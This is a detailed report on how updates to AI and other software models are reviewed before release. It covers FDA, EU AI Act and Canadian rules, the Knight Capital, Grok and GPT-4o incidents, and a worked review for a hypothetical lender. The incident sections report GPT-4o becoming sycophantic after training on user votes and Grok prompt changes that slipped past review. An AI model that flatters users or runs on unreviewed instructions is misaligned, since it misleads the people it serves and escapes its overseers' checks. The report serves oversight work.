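The plan required version 2 to meet the original targets, which were a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears. Version 2 also had to be "non-inferior" to version 1, meaning that the results had to show that neither figure was likely to have fallen by more than ten percentage points.

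The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom had supplied training data.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified (of 83) | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it correctly cleared (of 217) | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

The two versions agreed on 290 patients. From the totals, version 2 must have been correct on eight of the other ten. Ten disagreements are too few to show that version 2 is better, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues do not report a statistically significant improvement. But the plan required only evidence that version 2 was not much worse. The plausible change in sensitivity ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, well within the ten-point limit.

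A comparison like this cannot catch a weakness that both versions share. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, each version identified only 11.8% of those with the disease. Both versions would also benefit from any peculiarity of the 300 patients, who had already taken part in the trial of version 1. Reusing these patients made the comparison precise and inexpensive, but if a maker tested many candidate versions on them, one could eventually pass by luck.

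The FDA did not have to review these results before the update, because it had already authorised the method. But its quality rules required the maker to review and approve the design change and to document the approval. In February 2026 an international standard replaced most of those rules, but the FDA considers the standard's requirements substantially similar. A person therefore has to approve an update like Fibresolve's, but can work for the company that made the update.

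#### How many makers use these plans?

Few AI-enabled devices have predetermined change control plans, although the counts differ. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found authorised plans for 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices (5.4%) from 2023 to 2025. Almarie and colleagues found plans in the FDA's public summaries for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) in 2024.

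Part of the gap arises because the studies cover different years. The FDA authorised the first plan in Dabek's data in the third quarter of 2023, so the longer study includes months when no device had a plan. But this difference cannot easily explain the whole gap. If 28 of the 43 plans dated from 2024, only 15 would remain for 2023 and 2025 together, which would mean that use fell sharply just after the FDA published its final guidance.

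The studies probably counted different things. Dabek and colleagues looked for plans that the FDA had authorised, while Almarie and colleagues recorded whether a device's summary included one. A summary can refer to a plan that the FDA authorised earlier. Innolitics found that 12 of 86 authorisations in the second quarter of 2026 mentioned a plan, and that one of these, for the heart ultrasound device HeartFocus, referred to a plan the FDA had cleared in a previous application. The lists of devices may also differ, since 794 over three years is about 265 a year, well above 168.

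Even when a plan exists, users may not notice an update. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that, of the plans that explained how users would learn of changes, 70% relied on labels or instructions, 33% on messages in the software and 30% on direct correspondence. Some plans used more than one method. A doctor who overrides the software from habit is more likely to see a message on the screen than a revised manual.

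#### Has the FDA authorised a device that learns in use?

In November 2024, FDA official Jessica Paulsen said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive. There is no public sign that it has done so since. In the guidance, the FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates and advises makers to set clear boundaries for them. But the maker's duty to approve design changes is hard to reconcile with updates that install themselves, unless approving the boundaries counts as approving every change within them.

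McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that UpDoc announced FDA clearance in June 2026 for what the company calls the first medical software with a large language model that patients use directly. The announcement does not show that the model learns from the patients who use it, since a language model can have fixed weights.

Makers of devices that use language models cannot test a representative sample of everything patients might type. The FDA acknowledged this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The agency suggested assessing such devices somewhat as medicine assesses clinicians, with benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation. It would test the finished product, not just the underlying model. This matters for updates because another company often supplies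 that model, and the device maker may know little about how it works.

### Reassessing a changed system under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act reverses the default of a change control plan by letting a provider change a high-risk system without a new conformity assessment unless the change is a substantial modification. A conformity assessment checks that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes into use. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

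The EU AI Act treats a system as new after a substantial modification, and Article 43(4) requires another conformity assessment. However, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, notes that general EU product guidance lets a company skip tests on anything the change did not affect.

Article 43(4) also has an exemption for systems that keep learning. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. In CERRE's reading, the change must also stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

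This resembles the FDA's plan but differs greatly in who approves it. Providers of most systems on the Act's high-risk list, including credit scoring systems, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The hypothetical lender could therefore describe its future updates, judge them acceptable and rely on that judgement every night without involving an outside body. Many medical devices, however, need an outside assessor.

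The lender's protection against a bad update would then depend on how it had written the limits. Suppose its documentation allows nightly retraining as long as overall accuracy stays above a certain level. The payment company's faulty file made the model approve fewer weekly-paid applicants, but overall accuracy might still have stayed above that level. If the documentation also barred the approval rate for any pay group from moving by more than three percentage points, a fall from 70% to 60% would breach that limit, and the lender could no longer claim that it had planned the change.

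CERRE observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A provider that sets vague limits will seldom need a new assessment. The Act does not put numbers on the permitted range, so how often providers need a new assessment depends largely on whether assessors and authorities accept vague limits.

Two other articles apply even to updates that are not substantial modifications. Under Article 15(4), providers of systems that keep learning must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and must take measures against any feedback loops that remain. For the lender, one such measure could be to approve a random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse. Article 17 requires a quality management system with written procedures for managing modifications. As with the duty to monitor, financial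 institutions can largely satisfy this requirement by following their existing governance rules.

Neither article requires a second person to approve each version. A written procedure could provide for that, or it could describe an automatic test.

#### Where does routine maintenance end?

CERRE applies the definition to the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later starts using the system to judge existing employees for promotion, gives it attendance and performance records, and adds a tool that analyses videos of candidates. If the initial assessment did not anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. The retailer would then become the provider of the modified system, with all of a provider's duties.

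Smaller changes are harder to classify, and CERRE offers four:

- The retailer uses the unchanged system for all its vacancies, not just entry-level jobs.
- It retrains the model regularly on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts performance between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using controls that the vendor supplied.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one, and accuracy changes significantly.

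The retraining is the closest to the lender's case. An uneven effect on different groups could affect compliance with the Act's requirements on data and accuracy, even though the retraining looks like maintenance because it uses the same kind of data for the same purpose. The best test is probably what the vendor assessed at the start. If the vendor planned for annual retraining and set limits on differences between groups, a small shift should be acceptable. If it assessed only a static model, the retailer has a weaker case.

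Like the lender's threshold, the cut-off can be moved without altering the model, but moving it changes who reaches the shortlist. The vendor provided the control, which suggests that it foresaw some adjustment, but not necessarily every setting the control allows.

Replacing the underlying model seems the clearest of the four, because the old test results are weak evidence of how a different model will perform. But the vendor could argue that it had planned for replacements. Official guidance needs to specify whether "we will upgrade the model" is specific enough to count as a planned change.

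Small updates can also add up, as they can under an FDA plan. CERRE suggests that regulators consider checking periodically whether such updates have together become substantial. This is a sensible counterpart to the FDA's comparison with the original device, and would take far less work than a full reassessment after every update.

CERRE otherwise argues for a fairly narrow definition, so that fear of new obligations does not deter companies from improving their systems. Its series of papers received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition. The argument is still reasonable, because a provider might leave a known fault in place if every bug fix required a new assessment.

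Even testing an update can cause legal trouble if a company tries the candidate version on a few real users to compare its results with the current version's. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a separate route for such tests, with a testing plan, registration, supervision by the authorities and informed consent. If a lender quietly sent 5% of its applicants to a new model, a regulator could regard the trial as a release. The lender could avoid most of this problem by running the new model on copies of past applications instead.

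According to CERRE, the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026. CERRE wants them to include examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial, as existing EU guidance on medical software does. Draft guidance on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, already takes a similar approach, in which the test is whether a software update creates or increases a risk that the original assessment did not anticipate.

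#### A permitted update that upsets other systems

An update can pass its own test and still cause harm elsewhere. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate when suggesting doses of anaesthetic, and System C uses it to set how readily it alerts nurses after the operation. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds.

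The vendor of System A retrains it on more patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor declared the change in advance, so it probably does not count as a substantial modification. But the meaning of "high risk" has shifted slightly, and Systems B and C may now receive inputs outside the range their vendors tested.

Suppose the old version of System A rated many 80-year-olds as high-risk, and the new version correctly moves some of them into the low-risk class. System C alerts nurses at a higher heart rate for low-risk patients than for others. Its vendor chose that threshold when the low-risk class contained mostly younger patients. Nurses may now receive some alerts too late, although System A has improved and nobody has changed System C.

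A reviewer at System A's vendor would need to know about System C to catch this. The Act requires component suppliers to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information the provider needs. But CERRE finds little in the Act on how companies along the chain should tell each other about modifications. The FDA's impact assessment covers effects on the rest of the same device, which would not obviously include another vendor's alarm on a different ward. The hospital is best placed to see the whole chain, so it should ask for advance notice of updates and test the systems together.

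### Expert review before launch in Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board introduced in 2019, requires outside scrutiny more directly. It applies to federal departments that use automated systems to make or support administrative decisions, such as those on benefits or visas, but not to private lenders.

A department first completes an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels according to its likely effect on people. For systems at the second level or above, the department must arrange a peer review. It can consult a qualified expert, such as one from government, a university or a specialist contractor, and generally needs at least two experts at the highest level. It must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into production.

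Unlike self-assessment under the AI Act, the peer review brings in someone outside the project to examine the system, and the public can read the findings. But the reviewer only advises. A department could publish a critical review and launch the system anyway, although the directive requires approval from more senior levels of government for high-impact systems. At the two highest impact levels, a person must also make the final decision in each case.

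The directive requires peer review when a system launches, but not for each later version. Departments must monitor a system's results and update its impact assessment when its functions or scope change. A department that retrained a model on newer cases for the same task could reasonably conclude that neither had changed, and the published review would then describe a model no longer in use.

### Which rules require a person to approve each update?

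| Rule | Before launch | When the model changes later |
|---|---|---|
| Draft EU Annex 22, for critical uses | The manufacturer tests a static model | Staff must assess every change under change control |
| FDA change control plan | The FDA authorises the planned changes and their tests | The maker must review and approve design changes; the FDA does not review each one |
| EU AI Act | The provider, or for some systems an outside body, assesses the system and its planned changes | No new assessment if the change stays within the plan |
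| Canada's directive | Experts review systems from the second impact level upwards | No automatic duty to repeat the peer review |

Annex 22 comes closest to requiring human approval of every update, but it is still a draft and covers only medicine manufacturing. The FDA's rules also involve a person before a new version is released, at least while makers install updates manually. In both cases that person can be a company employee, so neither rule guarantees an independent review before release.

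The AI Act and the Canadian directive mainly require someone to examine the system, or the limits on its future changes, at the start. This early review can be enough if the limits are narrow and an automatic test measures the right things. It fails when a change causes harm that nobody thought to measure, as with applicants who are paid weekly.

Other rules may add a stricter check in particular industries, and US banks have separate guidance on model risk, SR 26-2. Under the AI Act alone, once its high-risk duties apply in December 2027, the lender could keep installing a new model every night without anyone looking at it, provided it had planned the retraining, documented the limits and kept within them.

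## What happened when updates went live without an effective second check?

Between 2012 and 2025, the trading firm Knight Capital and the AI companies xAI and OpenAI all released updates that went badly wrong. Knight had no second check, xAI's check was bypassed, and OpenAI overruled its own testers. People put these updates live, so the cases are evidence about review and only indirectly about models that update themselves. The cases are known because the updates failed, and companies rarely publicise an update that a reviewer stopped, so these three cannot show how often review works.

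### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a programme for retail investors on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part.

The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later described the technical details in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's engineers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A server with the new code would handle a flagged order correctly, but a server with the old code would start Power Peg. Power Peg no longer worked properly because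 in 2005 Knight had moved the counter used to detect when an order was complete, and had not retested the function afterwards.

Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

On the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The first went out at about 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

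When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders to the market for customers whose orders it had already filled. In 45 minutes, SMARS sent millions of orders while processing 212 customer orders, which led to more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million.

Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any control that would stop the orders. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started running Power Peg too. Rollback is safe only if the old version still works with the current inputs and systems. For example, if the hypothetical lender had changed its application form from annual to monthly income, restoring last month's model could make every applicant look poor because it would treat monthly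 income as annual.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. In its order, the SEC said that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and prevented the accident.

### Is the double-check only obvious in hindsight?

John Allspaw, who worked in web operations, objects to this kind of reasoning in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013). He argues that listing what people failed to do does not explain why their actions made sense to them at the time. The technician presumably believed that all eight servers had the new code, and the SEC's order does not explain that belief. He also asks whether anyone would judge Knight's precautions as harshly if the company had lost only $1,000.

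Allspaw adds that a review doesn't guarantee safety either. He cites the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who chaired a committee that reviewed the Space Shuttle's software in 1992. NASA was spending $100 million a year to maintain that code, and there were still worrying gaps.

A reader replied under Allspaw's article that the SEC had required automatic limits on orders since 2010, well before the accident. That is a good answer on the missing limits, but it does not show that a second technician would have found the missed server. Varma (2013), in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, considers the lack of a second technician perhaps the least serious of Knight's three main failures. The others were leaving unused code in place in 2003 and, worst of all, not retesting it in 2005.

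A second person who only read and signed the technician's report would probably have learned nothing. Comparing the files on all eight servers would very likely have revealed that one was different, even to someone who knew nothing about Power Peg. A short program could have made the same comparison. Reviewing the code itself would have been much harder, because the danger came from a reused flag and a function that Knight had not used for nine years.

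### Changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. A change to its system prompt, or standing instructions, takes effect immediately. In February 2025, an employee added an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Musk owns xAI. The employee had not asked anyone for confirmation, the company's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said, as reported by Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

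Users noticed the instruction because xAI let them read Grok's prompt, and the company then removed it. Babuschkin said "the system is working as it should". Public access to the prompt did expose the problem after release, but nobody had checked the change beforehand. This kind of public check also depends on the change being written in plain words. If the lender published its model's parameters, an applicant still could not tell from them that the model had become harsher on people who are paid weekly.

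At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt again, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as why business software is hard to replace. According to VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had circumvented its review process for prompts. The company promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

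xAI did not identify the person responsible or explain how the change got past the review. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the new checks would close the gap.

### Did xAI keep its promises?

Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to code that ran before Grok received a post, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update had added old instructions to Grok's prompt, including one not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

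This incident suggests that the promised review was too narrow. An employee who cannot edit the prompt without approval may still be able to change the code that assembles it. xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed the code update. In its full statement, reposted in *Groks instructies*, xAI says it tests changes to Grok, including the system prompt, before release. Either those tests did not cover this update or they missed its effects.

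The monitoring was also too slow. xAI's staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July but did not disable Grok's replies until 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later. The update was live for 16 hours. Afterwards xAI said it had added more monitoring and "pre-release processes", but did not describe them.

xAI did publish prompts, but not the instructions that caused this incident. The software developer Simon Willison found that the sentence about political correctness did not appear anywhere in the published history. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, recommended publishing prompts automatically whenever xAI put them into use, because its manual process was clearly inadequate. Otherwise the public may be reviewing a different prompt from the one Grok is using.

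By November 2025, xAI was regularly publishing Grok's prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). But in spring 2026, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI laboratory that published the prompts for its chat products. Willison may have discounted xAI's publications, or xAI may have stopped updating them.

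Much less public evidence exists about the promised review. On 21 July 2025, sixteen members of the US Congress asked xAI which checks it had introduced after the May incident and whether it had followed a different process before the July update (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). The same month, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released its new model, Grok 4, without a safety report, which made it hard for outsiders to judge the company's testing.

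In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), xAI commits to a full assessment of its most advanced models at least once a year, but says only that it "may" run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model or after a serious incident. The framework therefore does not guarantee a check of every update. It concerns large-scale risks, however, and xAI may have stricter rules for everyday prompt changes.

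Stronger review of employees' changes would not prevent harm that a company intends or accepts. In November 2026, two Democratic attorneys general alleged in lawsuits that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). If that is true, the company chose to build the feature, and an internal reviewer might have approved it.

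### OpenAI overrules its testers

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. This example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

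OpenAI had trained the update with several reward signals, which rate the model's responses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which can favour agreeable answers.

Changing the balance between signals can change which answer a model learns to prefer. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' votes give the candid answer 6 and the flattering one 9. If the votes count for 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 7.6 to 6.6. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 7. OpenAI has not published its weights, but it believes the update weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

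The update also included more recent data and changes to ChatGPT's memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. A reviewer therefore needs to test the finished candidate version, not just approve each change separately.

#### The tests and the testers' doubts

OpenAI tested the finished candidate, and the results of its automated tests, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, were generally good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

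OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the candidate to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who received the candidate preferred it and were more likely to return each day, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But the test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which OpenAI had also used to train the model, so the votes were weak evidence that its answers had improved.

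Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each candidate before release, said that this one felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI says that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate too eager to praise users and keep them talking. Three employees told them that the team had created an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy, which would mean that the team had identified the specific fault.

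OpenAI had to weigh the testers' doubts against good test results. It launched the update because users in the A/B test responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

Allspaw's warning about hindsight applies here too. OpenAI has not published how often its testers have doubts about updates that turn out well, and if they object to nearly everything, their objections are weak evidence of a problem. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch to test for flattery without abandoning the update.

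#### The rollback and the reforms

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, then began a rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI rolled back to an update from late March that still had the problem. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose the March version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

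They also found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. These cases show why a change in a chatbot's personality can be a safety issue, but they don't measure the harm from the April update, which was in use for only a few days.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. It said problems with honesty, reliability or personality could block a release, even if the A/B test looked good. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to its expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

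These reforms address the missing test and the low weight OpenAI gave to its testers' judgment, but they do not let testers block a release. Executives could still weigh a warning against good results and launch. The commercial pressure to do so also continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that a newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

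### Who knew, and who could stop the launch?

| Update | What someone could have found before release | Who knew | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | One server still had the old code | Apparently nobody | Knight's technology staff, but none had to check |
| Grok's prompt, February and May 2025 | The new instruction could distort Grok's answers | Whoever made the change knew its wording | A reviewer, but the change went live without approval |
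| GPT-4o, April 2025 | The model was too eager to please | Some expert testers had doubts | OpenAI's decision-makers, who chose to launch |

A remedy for one of these failures might not have helped with another. A second technician could have helped Knight, but OpenAI had already tested its update and had several groups of people review it. Giving reviewers a veto would not have stopped the changes to Grok's prompt, because the changes never reached them. xAI needed to make it impossible to bypass review, including through the code that assembles the prompt.

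Like Knight, the hypothetical lender has no reviewer. If it appointed one, it could still repeat OpenAI's mistake. The reviewer might report that approvals for weekly-paid applicants had fallen, and the head of lending might release the model anyway because its overall accuracy had improved. The lender would need to decide in advance whether the reviewer can refuse a release and who, if anyone, can overrule that refusal.

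The lender would also have less chance of catching a faulty update soon after release. Knight's losses appeared within minutes, and users of Grok and ChatGPT could post strange answers publicly, but a refused applicant would see nothing unusual to report.

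## How does a pre-release review work, step by step?

Suppose the hypothetical lender appoints a reviewer who did not build the model and has the power to refuse a release. The nightly job may still train new versions but can no longer install them. An engineer freezes a candidate version, the lender tests it against pass marks set beforehand, and the reviewer examines the results and records a decision. If the reviewer approves the version, the lender first uses it for a small share of applicants. The first candidate under the new system is the one trained on the payment company's faulty file.

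### Which changes need a review?

A rule that starts a review only when engineers retrain the model would miss many harmful changes. The internet company Cloudflare (2025) uses a machine-learning model to judge whether web traffic comes from bots. The model depends on a file listing the traits it should check, which software regenerated every five minutes and sent to the whole network. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries, though the model itself stayed the same. The file grew too big for the software that read it, and websites around the world returned errors for about three hours.

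In spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three causes, none of which changed the model's weights: a lower default setting for how long the model thinks, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt.

The lender's rule should therefore also cover a changed threshold, a redesigned application form and a new data supplier. The change-control rule in PIC/S's draft *Annex 22*, written for medicine manufacturing, would suit the lender. It requires staff to record every change and justify any decision not to retest. Most changes would then need only a short written assessment.

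### Freezing the candidate

The engineer stores a copy of the candidate that nobody can alter, together with its training records, code and settings. Without the training records, the reviewer might see that weekly-paid applicants fared worse but could not trace the problem to one file.

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing even one model parameter changes the hash, so comparing hashes reveals later alterations. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the hashes of a model's weights, configuration and data files and signs the list with one digital signature. The lender can use the signature to check that the version going live is the one it tested. The signature is not evidence of quality, because a company can also sign a bad model.

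Engineers often make small edits during a review. SLSA's *Source*, a standard for protecting software from tampering, requires reviewers to approve the final revision, including those edits. Even a small edit to a model can mean repeating the tests, because retraining may change scores unrelated to the fault the engineer meant to fix.

### Setting the pass marks before the test

Under the PIC/S draft, an expert in the manufacturing process is responsible for the pass marks, which the factory approves before testing starts. The pass marks can differ between subgroups but must be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. Staff must investigate and justify any failure, any departure from the test plan and any test data they left out.

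Before testing the update, the lender sets two requirements. Overall accuracy must not fall, and accuracy for any group with at least 500 test loans must not fall by more than two percentage points. If the lender set the requirements after seeing the results, the head of lending could look at a better overall figure and decide that a drop in accuracy for one small group was acceptable.

When test data are split off from a common pool, the draft requires that developers have never had access to them and that a log records who opens them. A small company that cannot keep its staff apart can use the four-eyes principle instead, which lets someone who may have seen the test data work on training only alongside a colleague who has not. Staff also record how many times they have used each test set, since heavy reuse lets some candidates pass by luck.

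A pre-release review can miss problems that its tests don't measure. Anthropic spent several weeks testing a new prompt line that limited the length of Claude's answers and found no decline in performance. After the release, broader testing found a 3% drop on one test, and the company removed the line four days after introducing it.

### What the reviewer checks

The engineer gives the reviewer an evidence file containing the test plan, the results for every group, any failures and a rollback plan. The reviewer should rerun at least some of the tests from the frozen files, because a summary can omit an awkward result even when no one means to mislead.

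Unlike a code reviewer, who can read the changed lines, the lender's reviewer would learn almost nothing from a list of thousands of altered parameters. It is more useful to check which facts about applicants drive the scores. The draft Annex 22 makes a review of these influences part of approving the test results. If pay frequency matters much more than before, the reviewer has reason to look at weekly-paid applicants even if the model met every pass mark.

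The reviewer also needs to see the surrounding system. Anthropic's reasoning bug got past several human and automated code reviews. The company later gave two of its models the faulty change and related code from other projects, and the newer model found the bug. This is mild evidence for giving reviewers more context, but Anthropic picked changes it already knew were faulty, so the exercise does not show how often the model would raise false alarms.

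### A better average and a worse group

The lender tests both versions on 10,000 past loans that it held out of training. A version is right about a loan if it would have approved a borrower who repaid or refused one who defaulted.

| | Test loans | Old version right | New version right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All borrowers | 10,000 | 9,100 (91.0%) | 9,160 (91.6%) | +60 |
| Paid weekly | 600 | 540 (90.0%) | 510 (85.0%) | −30 |
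| Everyone else | 9,400 | 8,560 (91.1%) | 8,650 (92.0%) | +90 |

The candidate passes the first mark and fails the second. Before refusing it, the reviewer should ask whether chance could explain the five-point drop. The standard error is the typical amount by which chance moves a result. If the two results came from separate samples of 600 loans, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.90 × 0.10/600 + 0.85 × 0.15/600) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points.

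The drop is 5/1.9, or about 2.6 standard errors. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large in either direction less than 1% of the time. The overall gain of 0.6 points is only about 1.5 standard errors, so the evidence for the harm is stronger than for the improvement.

But the samples are not separate, because both versions scored the same 600 loans. Most of those loans are easy or hard for both versions and reveal nothing about which is better. A paired test, known as McNemar's test, uses only the loans on which one version was right and the other wrong. Suppose the old version alone was right on 45 loans and the new version alone on 15. The difference is still 30 loans, and the number of standard errors is

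(45 − 15)/√(45 + 15) ≈ 3.9.

A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 7,000 tests. The paired test also narrows the plausible loss from 1.3–8.7 points to 2.5–7.5 points, which is entirely above the lender's two-point limit.

The paired test is more precise only because the versions mostly agree. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 132 loans, and the formula would give 2.6 again. The engineer has to supply the result for each loan because the totals don't show how often the versions disagreed.

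The test must also compare correct answers, not just outputs. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report a McNemar result of *p* = 1.00 for the two versions of their lung software, meaning no sign of a difference. That result is consistent with comparing the number of patients each version flagged, which was 63 for both. A paired test of correct answers would give a *p* of about 0.11. A lender could make the same mistake, because two versions of its software can approve the same number of people but different individuals.

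#### What to ask for next

The reviewer should next ask whether the test plan named weekly-paid borrowers as a group in advance. An analyst who searched 20 groups would have about a 16% chance of finding at least one gap of 2.6 standard errors, even if nothing had changed. A gap of 3.9 standard errors would still be statistically significant after accounting for such a search.

The reviewer should then ask for the 45 loans that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, split by type of mistake. Overall accuracy doesn't show this split, and it can be a poor measure of a lending model. If 5% of borrowers default, a model that approved everybody would be right 95% of the time. Suppose 41 of the 45 borrowers had repaid, so the new version would have been wrong to refuse them. That suggests the model has become too strict, and the reviewer can ask what changed in the training records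 for people who are paid weekly.

This should lead to the payment company's file. The engineer can retrain the model without it and see whether the drop disappears. The reviewer must also find out where the test loans' outcomes came from. If they came from the same faulty file, the test would count some punctual borrowers as defaulters and give the new version a better score for repeating the error. The true drop could then be larger than five points.

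The lender should reject this version and invite a corrected one, which may well keep the improvement for other borrowers. It should test the corrected version on some new loans as well, because the engineer has now used the original 10,000 to find the fault.

The record of the decision should identify the exact version by its hash, name the reviewer and give the reasons. On the software platform GitHub, a reviewer can approve or reject a release without leaving a comment, according to GitHub's *Review deployments*, but the lender should require one. The lender can also limit an approval to particular uses, as C3 AI's approval records allow. For example, it might approve a version for car loans but not for mortgages.

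### How software enforces a second approval

Under the four-eyes principle, which the US standards agency NIST calls dual authorisation, the software must block a change until a second person approves it. A written rule would not have stopped an employee from changing Grok's prompt on their own. NIST's text, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, requires both people to have the skills to judge the change and holds both accountable for it. NIST suggests rotating the duty so that the same two people do not collude.

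The first technical step is to separate permission to register a new model version from permission to approve it. Databricks' *MLflow 3 deployment jobs* describes a system that does this. A company can bar the model's owner from approving a version, or require separate approvals from its legal and security teams. But registering a version can also let an engineer run code with the owner's credentials, which could give the engineer powers the company meant to withhold. Databricks therefore recommends running the deployment job from an account with minimal permissions.

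Code needs the same protection as the model. Companies usually build their live software from one protected branch, a version of the code that only certain people may change. At its highest level, SLSA requires two trusted people to agree to each change to that branch. Each approval also applies only to the place it was given for, so code that reviewers approved for an experiment needs a new review before it enters the lending system.

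GitHub's default settings can defeat the purpose of a review. According to *Deployments and environments*, a company may list up to six reviewers for a release, but only one has to approve it. By default, the person who started the release can be that reviewer, and administrators can bypass the rules altogether. The company has to change a separate setting to prevent each of these.

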